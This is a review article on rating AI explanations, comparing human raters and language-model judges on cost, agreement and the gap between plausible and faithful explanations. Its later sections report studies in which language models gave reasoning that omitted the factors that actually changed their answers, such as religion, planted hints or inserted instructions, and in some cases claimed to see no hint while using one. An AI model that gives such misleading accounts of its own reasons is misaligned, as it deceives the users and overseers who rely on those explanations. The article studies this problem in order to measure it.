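# Human raters and language-model judges of explanation quality: cost, scale and the confusion of plausible with faithful

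## What an explanation can be rated for

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to give people reasons for what a machine-learning model does. Large language models and many simpler systems compute their outputs from many learned numbers, and nobody can read a reason off those numbers directly. Researchers have therefore devised methods that produce explanations, and someone has to judge their quality. People have traditionally done this by scoring explanations on a scale or choosing the better of two. Language models now do much of this work at lower cost. Both kinds of rater see only the explanation and perhaps the corresponding input and output, but some of the qualities they have to rate are not visible there.

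An explanation here is any account of why a model gave an output, and that model is the explained model. A language-model judge is a language model prompted to score or compare explanations against stated criteria.

### One refusal, four kinds of explanation

A refused loan illustrates the main things an explanation can be rated for. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained a model to predict bad credit risk from German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applications made in Germany in the 1970s. The model estimated one applicant's risk at 70 percent, above the researchers' 25 percent threshold for refusal. The applicant wanted 48 months to repay, compared with an average of about 18 for approved applicants, and had between 0 and 200 Deutschmarks in a checking account.

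A feature attribution explains the refusal by scoring each input feature's contribution. SHAP, the most widely used method for data in tables, averages a feature's effect on the prediction over all possible combinations of features. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, *Explainability for Large Language Models*, 2023). For the loan applicant, SHAP produces a ranked list of features with scores such as +0.135.

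A written rationale puts the reasons into prose. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave a language model the three highest-ranked SHAP features and the applicant's details, and had it write a letter. The letter listed the length of the loan first and the low account balance second as factors against the applicant, and added that their credit history had counted in their favour.

When a language model makes the decision itself, it usually writes out some reasoning before the answer. Readers commonly take this text, called the chain of thought, as an explanation. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers in this way.

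The remaining kind of explanation describes a component inside the model. A researcher might label one unit of a neural network "active when an application mentions missed payments". The label describes the unit's behaviour across many applications, so it helps to explain a particular refusal only if the unit was active for that applicant and pushed the output towards refusal.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

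Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing and sensible the explanation seems to its reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew roughly this distinction, proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, and argued that human judgement can measure only plausibility. Their companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's prediction was correct. Usefulness is how much an explanation helps its reader do something, such as predict the model's outputs, catch its errors or make a better application next time.

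Lending law shows why the distinction matters in practice. A creditor in the United States who refuses an applicant must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires faithfulness, since the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) says the notices also have an educational purpose, which is to let applicants see where they fell short and correct mistakes in their records. That purpose calls for usefulness, and neither it nor the accuracy requirement mentions whether the notice sounds convincing.

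A loan-approval study by Arcuschin and colleagues provides an example of an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The researchers made pairs of applications that differed in a single attribute and compared the decisions. In one pair, a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but the model's reasoning mentioned only finances. When it refused the loan, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. When it approved the loan, it treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. A reader who saw only one of these explanations would find it plausible.

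One changed decision could be due to chance, so the evidence comes from all 2,500 inputs. Across them, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. The effect is small, and the debt ratio may well have mattered too. The explanation is unfaithful because it omits a factor that also affected the decision.

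An explanation can be faithful but implausible if the model works in a way people would not expect. Arcuschin and colleagues found that two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved loan applications written in a formal tone more often than informal ones, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points, mostly without mentioning tone. If an application was refused because of its informal tone, an accurate letter to the applicant would have to list tone among the reasons. They did not ask raters to judge such letters, but a loan officer would probably think that reason was a mistake and give the letter a lower rating.

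The SHAP list for the German applicant can be faithful to the credit model and still be useless to the person who receives it. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that a lay applicant cannot be expected to know what +0.135 means or how it compares with the other scores. The written letter is meant to solve this, but the language models in their study sometimes made statements that were plausible and false. The researchers checked the letters against the SHAP scores. A letter that passes this check is faithful to the scores, but only as faithful to the credit model as the scores are.

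An explanation can avoid technical language and still not be useful. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, each risk factor adds to the log-odds of default, a rescaled probability on which contributions can be summed. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 together, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley calculation, the method behind SHAP, splits the joint effect evenly and assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. If the record of credit use were wrong, correcting it would remove the full 4, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Reporting the effect of changing each factor alone can also omit relevant factors. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing one changes nothing,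 so the report would omit both.

### Rating, predicting and intervening

An evaluator can ask a person or a language-model judge to rate an explanation for any of the three qualities, though the rating may not measure the quality it is meant to. In a user study in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), for example, participants consider a customer with four existing loans whom a bank has refused. They choose the more useful feedback for the customer from two sentences, one saying that the bank would still have refused with two loans and the other that it would still have refused with three. Their answers show which sentence looks more useful. Testing whether either sentence helps a customer requires a task that the customer performs after reading it.

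A second approach is to have a human or machine use the explanation to predict the explained model's outputs on other inputs. This predictor, called a simulator, does not judge the explanation. Simulatability is the accuracy of its predictions.

The third is to intervene, by changing the input, the reasoning text or the inside of the model and observing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The simplest intervention test removes the features named in the explanation. Suppose the loan letter names repayment period and account balance. The evaluator replaces both with values typical of approved applicants, leaves the rest of the application alone and runs the model again. If the estimated risk falls from 70 percent to 20 percent, the refusal depended on those features. If it stays at 68 percent, the letter was wrong about them.

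Researchers call the size of that fall comprehensiveness. With *s* for the model's score in favour of its decision, *x* for the input and *R* for the named features,

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*),

and a large value counts in the explanation's favour. The companion measure keeps only the named features and removes everything else:

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R*).

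Here a small value is good, because it means that the named features can support the decision by themselves.

The two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with an artificial four-feature model, whose score can be scaled so that the decision's initial probability is 1.00.

| Features named | Probability after removing them | Probability with only them kept |
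|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Features 3 and 4 rank first on removal, and features 2 and 3 rank first on retention. Removing the features one at a time lowers the probability by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so features 1 and 2 are the most important when tested singly, yet as a pair, in the top row, they rank last in both columns. The arithmetic is correct. "Because of the repayment period" can mean that the refusal depended on the period or that the period was enough to cause it, and the evaluator has to decide which claim to evaluate before choosing a test.

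Removing a feature is also difficult in practice. In a loan application, it means replacing the feature's value with another, and the result depends on the replacement. Shanklin and colleagues favour a comparison with applicants just good enough for approval, since the notice is supposed to explain why this applicant fell short. Zhao and colleagues note that removing features one at a time ignores correlations between them and tends to create inputs unlike any the model had in its training data. Some language models remain highly confident even after researchers delete words from a question until it is nonsense.

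Evaluators can test a chain of thought by changing it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes experiments that cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes into it. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely on the text. Evaluators can also alter the model's weights. If an explanation method gives the same output after the weights are randomised, it cannot be providing information about the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites this result in arguing that a proper check must be able to refute the explanation.

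All of these tests are indirect because the decision process cannot be observed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that the tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions vary between tasks and models. Still, an intervention test can expose an unfaithful explanation that reads well, and there is no obvious way to do that by rating the text alone.

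### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels

Much of the vocabulary for such evaluations comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). They sorted evaluations by whether people take part and how closely the task resembles real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, doctors use the explanations to make diagnoses, or a lawyer uses them to look for discrimination in a lender's decisions, and the experimenter measures how well they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with how well people do when given explanations written by other people. This evidence is strong because it concerns the system's purpose, but collecting it is expensive because it takes experts' time.

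Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task, so that lay participants can replace experts. Participants may choose the better of two explanations (binary forced choice), predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output (counterfactual simulation). A rejected applicant who wants to know how to qualify faces the last of these problems.

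Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. It relies on a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the proxy. They also allowed it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

The scheme does not specify which quality an experiment measures. Forced choice and forward simulation are both human-grounded, but forced choice collects participants' opinions about an explanation, while forward simulation has them use it. The scheme also was not designed with language-model judges in mind, which replace the participants in a forced choice. By its logic, a judge is another stand-in that needs validating. Agreement with human raters would be the natural standard, but it can validate the judge only for qualities that the humans were able to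 assess.

### Measuring agreement

Reliability is how much repeated or independent ratings of the same item agree. If two people sort 100 explanations into good and bad and agree on 84, their raw agreement is 84 percent. Validity is how well a rating measures the quality it is meant to measure. Ratings can be perfectly reliable without being valid, as when two raters call the same ten chains of thought faithful but intervention tests show that only four are.

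Raw agreement flatters raters who give one verdict most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

If both raters call 80 of the 100 explanations good, they would agree on 68 by chance, so 84 percent agreement gives a kappa of (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5. The same percentage gives a higher kappa when the verdicts are evenly balanced. Arcuschin and colleagues had two annotators judge whether a model's reasoning cited a given factor as a reason for its decision, and they reached a kappa of 0.737 on 100 samples. The language model that did this job in the main experiments matched the human consensus 84 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.67. The best of the eight models tested matched it 90 percent of the time, for a kappa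 of 0.79. These figures measure agreement about what a text says, which a careful reader can settle by reading it. The evidence that the text was unfaithful came from the paired applications.

Spearman correlation suits scores on a scale. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. If people rank five explanations 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a judge ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the correlation is 0.8. Adding two points to all of the judge's scores would not change it.

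AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a random member of the group that should score higher actually outscores a random member of the other group, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The German credit model has an AUROC of 0.783, which means that, given one applicant who was a bad risk and one who was not, it assigns the higher risk to the bad risk about 78 times in 100. AUROC can also measure how well a judge's scores separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

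## What human evaluation costs and how far raters disagree

Researchers usually validate a language-model judge by comparing its ratings with people's. They can collect only as many human ratings as they can afford, and they can prove less from the comparison when those ratings are inconsistent.

### What a study pays for

In the cheapest kind of study, members of the public fill in an online form. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, had a language model rate explanations of other models' predictions, then hired 48 people through the recruitment site Prolific to see whether they gave similar ratings. Each participant received £6.50 for 20 to 30 minutes, or about £15.60 an hour. They all read the same six explanations of one prediction, about whether a telephone customer would cancel, and scored each on eight qualities such as clarity, actionability and faithfulness.

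The researchers did not report the total cost, but it can be calculated. Participants were paid £312 for 2,304 ratings, or about 14p per rating before platform fees. The language model produced 138,016 ratings in the main study. At the same price, collecting one human rating for each of those would cost about £18,700 and take participants about 1,200 hours. Collecting five for each, so that one careless reader could not decide a score, would cost about £93,000.

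These sums leave out the researchers' time. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues had to write the survey, get approval from a university ethics commission, collect informed consent and store the responses securely. Much of this work is the same for 48 participants as for 480, so it takes more time per participant in small studies.

Selecting and training raters can take longer than the rating itself. For *ACORN*, a collection of 3,500 written explanations of answers to commonsense questions, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) gave a qualification test to 700 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They invited the best 201 to trial rounds, clarified the guidelines where workers were confused, and picked 28 by hand. Five of the 28 then rated each explanation on eight criteria, for a total of 140,000 ratings.

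Brassard and colleagues paid ACORN's raters $0.25 per task, or roughly $20 an hour. If one task covered one explanation, the main round cost $4,375 before fees, about 3 cents per rating. A rating in XAI-Arena cost several times more, although the hourly pay was similar, because it took about 31 seconds rather than about 6. ACORN's raters read explanations of a sentence or two about everyday events, while XAI-Arena's participants had to make sense of SHAP scores. The £18,700 estimate could therefore be several times too high or too low for a different kind of explanation.

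Experts are far more expensive. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, studied a model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They wanted lawyers to assess passages that two explanation methods had picked out as the model's reasons. The literature offered little guidance, so four legal experts first labelled twelve pilot decisions in successive rounds, meeting to resolve disagreements and revise the instructions. All four then assessed ten more documents at about an hour each, so this step alone took about 40 hours of lawyers' time before the main evaluation began. The researchers said they limited the main evaluation to ten cases because the expert work cost "thousands of EUR".

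Mistakes in running a study also raise its cost. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, a study by Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), some charts did not appear on participants' screens and a faulty form let people skip questions. Only 7 of the 20 participants rated everything, so the researchers had to bring in additional raters to supply the missing ratings.

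### Why the cost multiplies

Results for one explanation method on one model are weak evidence about other methods or models. Comparing five methods on three datasets and four types of model, for four audiences, means testing 5 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 240 combinations. With one explanation per combination, eight criteria and 48 raters, this would cost about £12,500 at XAI-Arena's price per rating. Adding a sixth method would cost another £2,500. Using three explanations per combination, so that the result does not depend on one odd example, would triple the total.

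XAI-Arena used a language model for a design roughly like this one, having it rate from the viewpoints of a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user. The human participants saw two methods, two models and one customer. Running the full design with humans would require real developers and data scientists, who would probably have to be paid more than £15.60 an hour.

### Why raters disagree

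Repeated ratings are necessary because raters often disagree. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa but also works for more than two raters and for ordered ratings.

In ACORN, the same pool of trained workers rated the same explanations, and their agreement ranged from high to poor depending on the criterion.

| Question put to the raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
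|---|---|
| Which answer does the explanation support? | 0.87 |
| Does it show the difference between the answers? | 0.78 |
| Is it relevant to the question and answer? | 0.66 |
| How good is it overall? | 0.61 |
| How much new information does it add? | 0.44 |
| Does it contain unnecessary statements? | 0.43 |
| Are the stated facts generally true? | 0.40 |
| Is it coherent, grammatical and fluent? | 0.37 |

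A rater can answer the first two questions by pointing to the text. For "unnecessary" and "fluent," raters have to set their own threshold, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close each rater was to it. The low alpha for factual accuracy is more surprising. It may be partly because 84 percent of the explanations counted as factual, since alpha, like kappa, tends to be lower when most verdicts are the same.

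Better instructions can help raters agree. The four lawyers in the human-rights study had to define more precisely when a passage "supports" a conclusion. They then reached an alpha for individual passages of 0.73 for one explanation method and 0.53 for the other. Even with shared guidelines, these specialists agreed less about some material than crowdworkers did about which answer an explanation supports.

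Agreement also depends on the type of explanation, even when raters answer the same question. Feustel and colleagues asked laypeople how useful various explanations were. Alpha was 0.77 for counterfactual explanations, which describe how a change in the input would alter the decision, and 0.11 for explanations based on SHAP. An average over both types would hide how little these laypeople agreed about the SHAP explanations.

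Fatigue is another likely source of inconsistency, but none of these studies measured it. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues did limit each person to six explanations to keep the burden manageable, and Feustel and colleagues tested only one language model for a similar reason. A larger comparison therefore needs more raters, because longer sessions could make later ratings worse.

### Experts and lay readers

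Feustel and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of expert and lay ratings. They took 20 dialogues in which users asked about a model's decision on a loan or its assessment of diabetes risk. One set of answers came from fixed templates, and a language model wrote the other set from the same information. Nine AI experts and eleven laypeople rated both on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers told them to count anything absent from the supplied material as incorrect, however plausible.

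Both experts and laypeople found the language model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. Experts rated the templates higher on factual correctness (4.54 against 3.82), while laypeople rated the language model slightly higher (3.79 against 3.59). Feustel and colleagues describe this as a reversal, but the lay difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). It is safer to conclude that experts saw a drop in accuracy and laypeople did not.

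Even the experts' result should be treated with caution. Their alpha for factual correctness was 0.02, and the laypeople's was 0.04, even though the researchers calculated both from the three most consistent raters in each group. The experts tended to give the language model lower scores without agreeing on which answers were wrong. The significance test also treats about 125 scores per condition as independent, although they all came from a small group of people, so the evidence looks stronger than it is.

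The SHAP answers provide more convincing evidence because the researchers identified an error in them. They had flipped the direction of a bar chart to make it easier for lay users, and the language model sometimes read the bars in the usual direction despite its instructions. Experts rated its answers 2.35 for correctness, compared with 4.55 for the templates. Laypeople also tended to rate the templates as more correct, by 3.91 to 3.29, but they still preferred the language model's answers overall. Researchers who asked only lay readers for their preference would have chosen the version with the mistakes. Even expert ratings may not measure faithfulness to the model itself, since these experts only compared the answers with the explanation they had been given.

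### How many raters are enough

The number of raters needed depends on whether researchers want a verdict on each explanation or a comparison between methods. For verdicts on single explanations, Brassard and colleagues tested how well smaller panels reproduced the majority vote of all five raters. Four raters gave a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the full panel, and three gave 0.89. This suggests that a fourth rater adds little, but both correlations are inflated because the smaller panels' votes also count in the full panel's. A fresh panel of three would probably match less closely.

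Comparing the average ratings of two methods usually takes many more people. If separate groups rate each method, the standard approximation for the number of people per group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *SD*² / *d*²,

where *SD* is the standard deviation of the ratings and *d* is the difference that the study should be able to detect. The constants limit the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent and give an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference of that size.

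If ratings on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the smallest difference worth detecting is half a point, the formula gives 142 people per group, or 284 in total. At XAI-Arena's price, one session each would cost about £1,850. Detecting a quarter-point difference would take four times as many people, about 565 per group, and cost about £7,300.

Having everyone rate both methods requires fewer people, since it removes the effect of some people rating more generously than others. If each person's two scores correlate at 0.5, a study with 71 people in total can detect the half-point difference. Under the same assumptions, XAI-Arena, with 48 participants, could reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 points.

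When ratings are cheap, researchers can collect enough of them to detect much smaller differences. In XAI-Arena, a language model rated the clarity of explanations of individual predictions at 5.72 on average, and that of explanations of a model's overall behaviour at 5.58. With thousands of ratings, that gap of 0.14 was statistically significant. Detecting it with separate groups of human raters would take about 1,800 people per group, although a difference so small may not matter to any reader.

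Adding raters also does not make up for having too few explanations. A thousand people who read the same six explanations would give precise averages for those six, all of which concern one customer. The study would still not show how people respond when the same methods are used to explain a medical diagnosis or a house price.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Most papers on explanation methods report no user study, which is unsurprising given these costs, though the exact share depends on which papers one counts. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed papers from 2014 to 2020 and found that about 20 percent included an evaluation with users. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable. Quantitative evaluation became somewhat more common over the period,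 but the share of papers with user evaluations stayed roughly constant.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, reported a much lower figure. They searched a large database and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". They read those 253 papers and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the original 18,254, included a study with people.

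That figure is probably a lower bound, because the 253 papers exclude any that describe a user study only in the main text, and many of the 18,254 may not have been meant to propose an explanation method. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search is imprecise but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 percent. Nauta and colleagues covered about 300 papers from leading conferences, where reviewers may demand more evidence. The two reviews differ on what share of explanation methods are tested on their intended users, but both found that most are published without such a test.

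### Crowdworkers who answer with language models

Ratings collected from people may now come partly from language models. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about privacy and drones in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs to flag participants who appeared to have written at least one open-ended answer with a language model. In the standard version of the survey, they flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98 percent on their platform, so screening by approval rate did not prevent the problem.

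Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a language model, and their definition of use includes people who wrote their own answer and had a model correct the grammar. Still, these uncertainties do not easily explain such a large difference between the platforms. They cite lower earlier estimates, including one that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model in a summarisation task.

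Countermeasures had mixed results. When the researchers asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged none of them for using it. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting, which reduced apparent use of language models but also lowered the quality of the answers. It seems that some workers who would have submitted fluent machine-written answers wrote poor ones themselves instead.

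The study covers written answers, whereas most ratings of explanations are clicks on a scale. Clicking a number is quicker than consulting a chatbot, so raters are less tempted to cheat. This is less of a safeguard against browser agents, which can complete a whole form by themselves. Xu and Malkin saw no sign of them among their participants. In separate trials, agents from several companies often identified themselves as AI or refused to answer, but the data predate the wide availability of such tools.

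For anyone validating a language-model judge, participants who ask a language model for their answers are a worse problem than careless ones. They could raise the agreement between the judge and the supposed human ratings, because the researchers would be comparing one language model with another. Random clicking lowers that agreement and makes the judge look worse.

### When a small study is enough

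A small study can be enough when the effect is large, so not every evaluation needs hundreds of participants. With the same standard deviation of 1.5, the sample-size formula requires only about nine people per group for a difference of two points. The gap in the experts' scores for SHAP answers was about that size, and Feustel and colleagues found it with 20 ratings on each side.

In the human-rights study, one lawyer looked at the passages that each of two methods had extracted from ten cases and decided whether they supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to infer it. Nine of the first method's ten sets failed on both counts, as did seven of the second's. If each set had an even chance of failing, nine or more failures would occur about 1 percent of the time and seven or more about 17 percent. Ten cases are therefore enough to conclude that the first method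 usually fails, but they leave some doubt about the second.

One lawyer's verdict would normally be weak evidence because raters disagree so much, but here anyone can check the reasons for it. Many of the extracted passages were fragments such as "stated that, based", and others stopped just before the word on which the legal point depended. The same lawyer rated passages chosen by a colleague as far more sufficient, so the standard was probably not impossible to meet.

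Comments like these are an advantage of small studies because they show what went wrong, not just how often. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that purely quantitative studies examined an average of about four properties of an explanation, while studies that combined questionnaires with methods such as interviews examined almost seven.

Suh and colleagues found papers that relied on two or three experts, and many that did not disclose how the participants were related to the authors. Some asked participants only whether an explanation was "explainable", or had them compare it with an alternative that contained grammatical errors or logical flaws. More participants would have made these answers more precise but no more informative.

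## Why ratings of faithfulness drift towards plausibility

Raters who score faithfulness cannot see the process that an explanation is supposed to describe, so they tend to judge whether the explanation makes sense, and their scores end up measuring plausibility. Adding raters to a study cancels out their individual quirks but does not correct this shared mistake.

### What a rater can and cannot see

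Herman (2017) gave an early version of this argument in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. Herman distinguished descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the reader's knowledge, preferences or expectations. People understand and trust a model more when it matches what they expect. Herman warned that if their expectations are wrong, human evaluation can reward an explanation for matching those expectations even as it becomes less faithful.

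Jacovi and Goldberg argued that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one. They similarly objected to scoring explanations against answers supplied by people, because those answers reflect what a person thinks the model should do, which may not be what it did.

Neither paper sets the argument out in steps, but together they support this one:

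1. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and the mechanism that produced the output.
2. A rater sees the input, the output and the explanation, but not the mechanism.
3. If two models reach the same output from the same input by different mechanisms, and the same explanation accompanies both, raters will on average give both the same score.
4. A score can therefore track faithfulness only as far as something visible happens to go along with it.

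In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a language model predicts that a patient is at risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin level, but it actually relied on something irrelevant, such as the weekday of the appointment. Suppose a second model makes the same prediction and gives the same explanation, but did rely on the blood results. A physician would read the same text in both cases and could not use medical knowledge to tell which model wrote it.

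Jacovi and Goldberg also note that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, the two epilepsy models must disagree about some patients, but they can still agree about the one the physician is seeing. A rater might discover the difference by comparing their predictions for enough other patients, but would then be testing the models rather than rating an explanation.

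The argument can also take a mathematical form. Let *S* be everything the rater sees, *R* the rating, and *F* a variable that is 1 if the explanation is faithful and 0 if it is not. The claim is that *R* and *F* are conditionally independent given *S*:

*P*(*R* | *S*, *F*) = *P*(*R* | *S*).

For explanations that look the same to the rater, knowing which ones are faithful does not help to predict the rating. It follows that, over a whole collection of explanations,

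Cov(*R*, *F*) = Cov(*r*(*S*), *p*(*S*)).

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here *r*(*S*) is the average rating of explanations that look like *S*, and *p*(*S*) is the share of those explanations that are faithful. If that share is the same whatever the text looks like, the covariance is zero, however careful the raters are. Ratings can be informative when the share varies with features of the text that raters respond to.

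### Two hundred explanations

Suppose raters assess 200 explanations, half of them faithful. Ninety percent of the faithful explanations and 80 percent of the unfaithful ones are plausible. The raters approve whatever is plausible.

| | Plausible (approved) | Implausible (rejected) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unfaithful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The raters approve 170 explanations, of which 80 (47 percent) are unfaithful, compared with 50 percent if explanations were picked at random. The raters agree perfectly with each other (kappa of 1), but the kappa between their verdicts and the truth is only 0.10. Their approval separates faithful from unfaithful explanations with an AUROC of 0.55.

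Real raters are less consistent. If each rater approves a plausible explanation 80 percent of the time and an implausible one 30 percent of the time, then on average 48.3 percent of the explanations a single rater approves will be unfaithful. Taking the majority vote of a very large panel removes the inconsistency and lowers the figure to 47.1 percent, but adding more raters does not lower it further.

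Ratings can also improve when faithfulness does not. If a developer polishes the explanations until 95 of the 100 unfaithful ones are plausible, the approval rate rises from 85 to 92.5 percent, and the unfaithful share of the approved explanations rises to 51 percent. Herman expected something like this to happen across the field, because researchers publish and imitate the methods that score best. Agarwal and colleagues see similar pressure in the training of language models. Developers commonly reward models for responses that human evaluators prefer, and evaluators can prefer a coherent explanation without knowing whether it is true of the model.

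These figures are invented, and different ones would change the conclusion. If only 10 percent of the unfaithful explanations were plausible, the raters would approve 100 explanations, of which only 10 would be unfaithful. Ratings can fail, but how badly depends on how often real explanations are unfaithful and on whether the unfaithful ones look less plausible.

### Explanations that omit what changed the answer

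Turpin, Michael and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence that language models write plausible but unfaithful explanations, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put a bias into the prompt, for instance by arranging the options so that the correct answer always came first. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), such biases systematically influenced the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

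Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. The model chose option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football and Silva is a skilful player. When the labels were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throw-ins. A football fan would reject the second explanation as false, but someone who knew little about the game might accept either. Neither explanation shows that the model seemed to be sticking with the letter B.

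In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied a similar test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer, or the answer itself hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Young reports that it did in 25 percent of cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The chains that left the hint out were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a rater who took length as a sign of thoroughness would have favoured the unfaithful ones.

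Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the kind of hint, and was 35.5 percent for the least acknowledged kind. Assuming that half of all explanations are unfaithful would be too pessimistic for some of these models and too optimistic for others. The rates also cover only answers that a hint had changed, and ordinary questions do not contain planted hints.

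The rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three automated methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invite the model to defer to someone's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely above chance.

Ratings also depend on how much of the text a rater sees, and several companies show users a summary of the reasoning or only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint, and checked the reasoning and the final answer separately for mentions of the hint. Neither mentioned it in 11.8 percent of cases. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases. The mismatch between reasoning and answer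 ranged from 19.6 percent of cases for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash.

A hidden influence can also be in the reasoning itself. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted an instruction into a model's reasoning to leave out an expected item. One instruction was to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. As the title indicates, the insertions affected the outputs, but the models did not disclose them.

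Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint may only be incomplete, since a short text cannot report everything that happens in a large computation. They gave hinted questions to three small language models, and the usual test classed at least 80 percent of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the chains that failed. One replaces the chain of thought with an ellipsis and counts the original as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings more than 20 percent of the failed chains passed, and in one setting 60 percent did.

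Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, one model had a close to 90 percent chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 chains of thought. They take this as a sign that the model could report the hint but often left it out for brevity. But a model that mentioned the hint in only about 13 percent of its answers would reach the same figure, and a rater normally sees one answer. Extra attempts made little difference when the hints were in the metadata or were black squares that marked an option.

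Calling an explanation "incomplete" is fair when it omits a minor factor, but generous when it omits a hint that decided the answer, and the word does not cover false statements. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while demonstrably using one.

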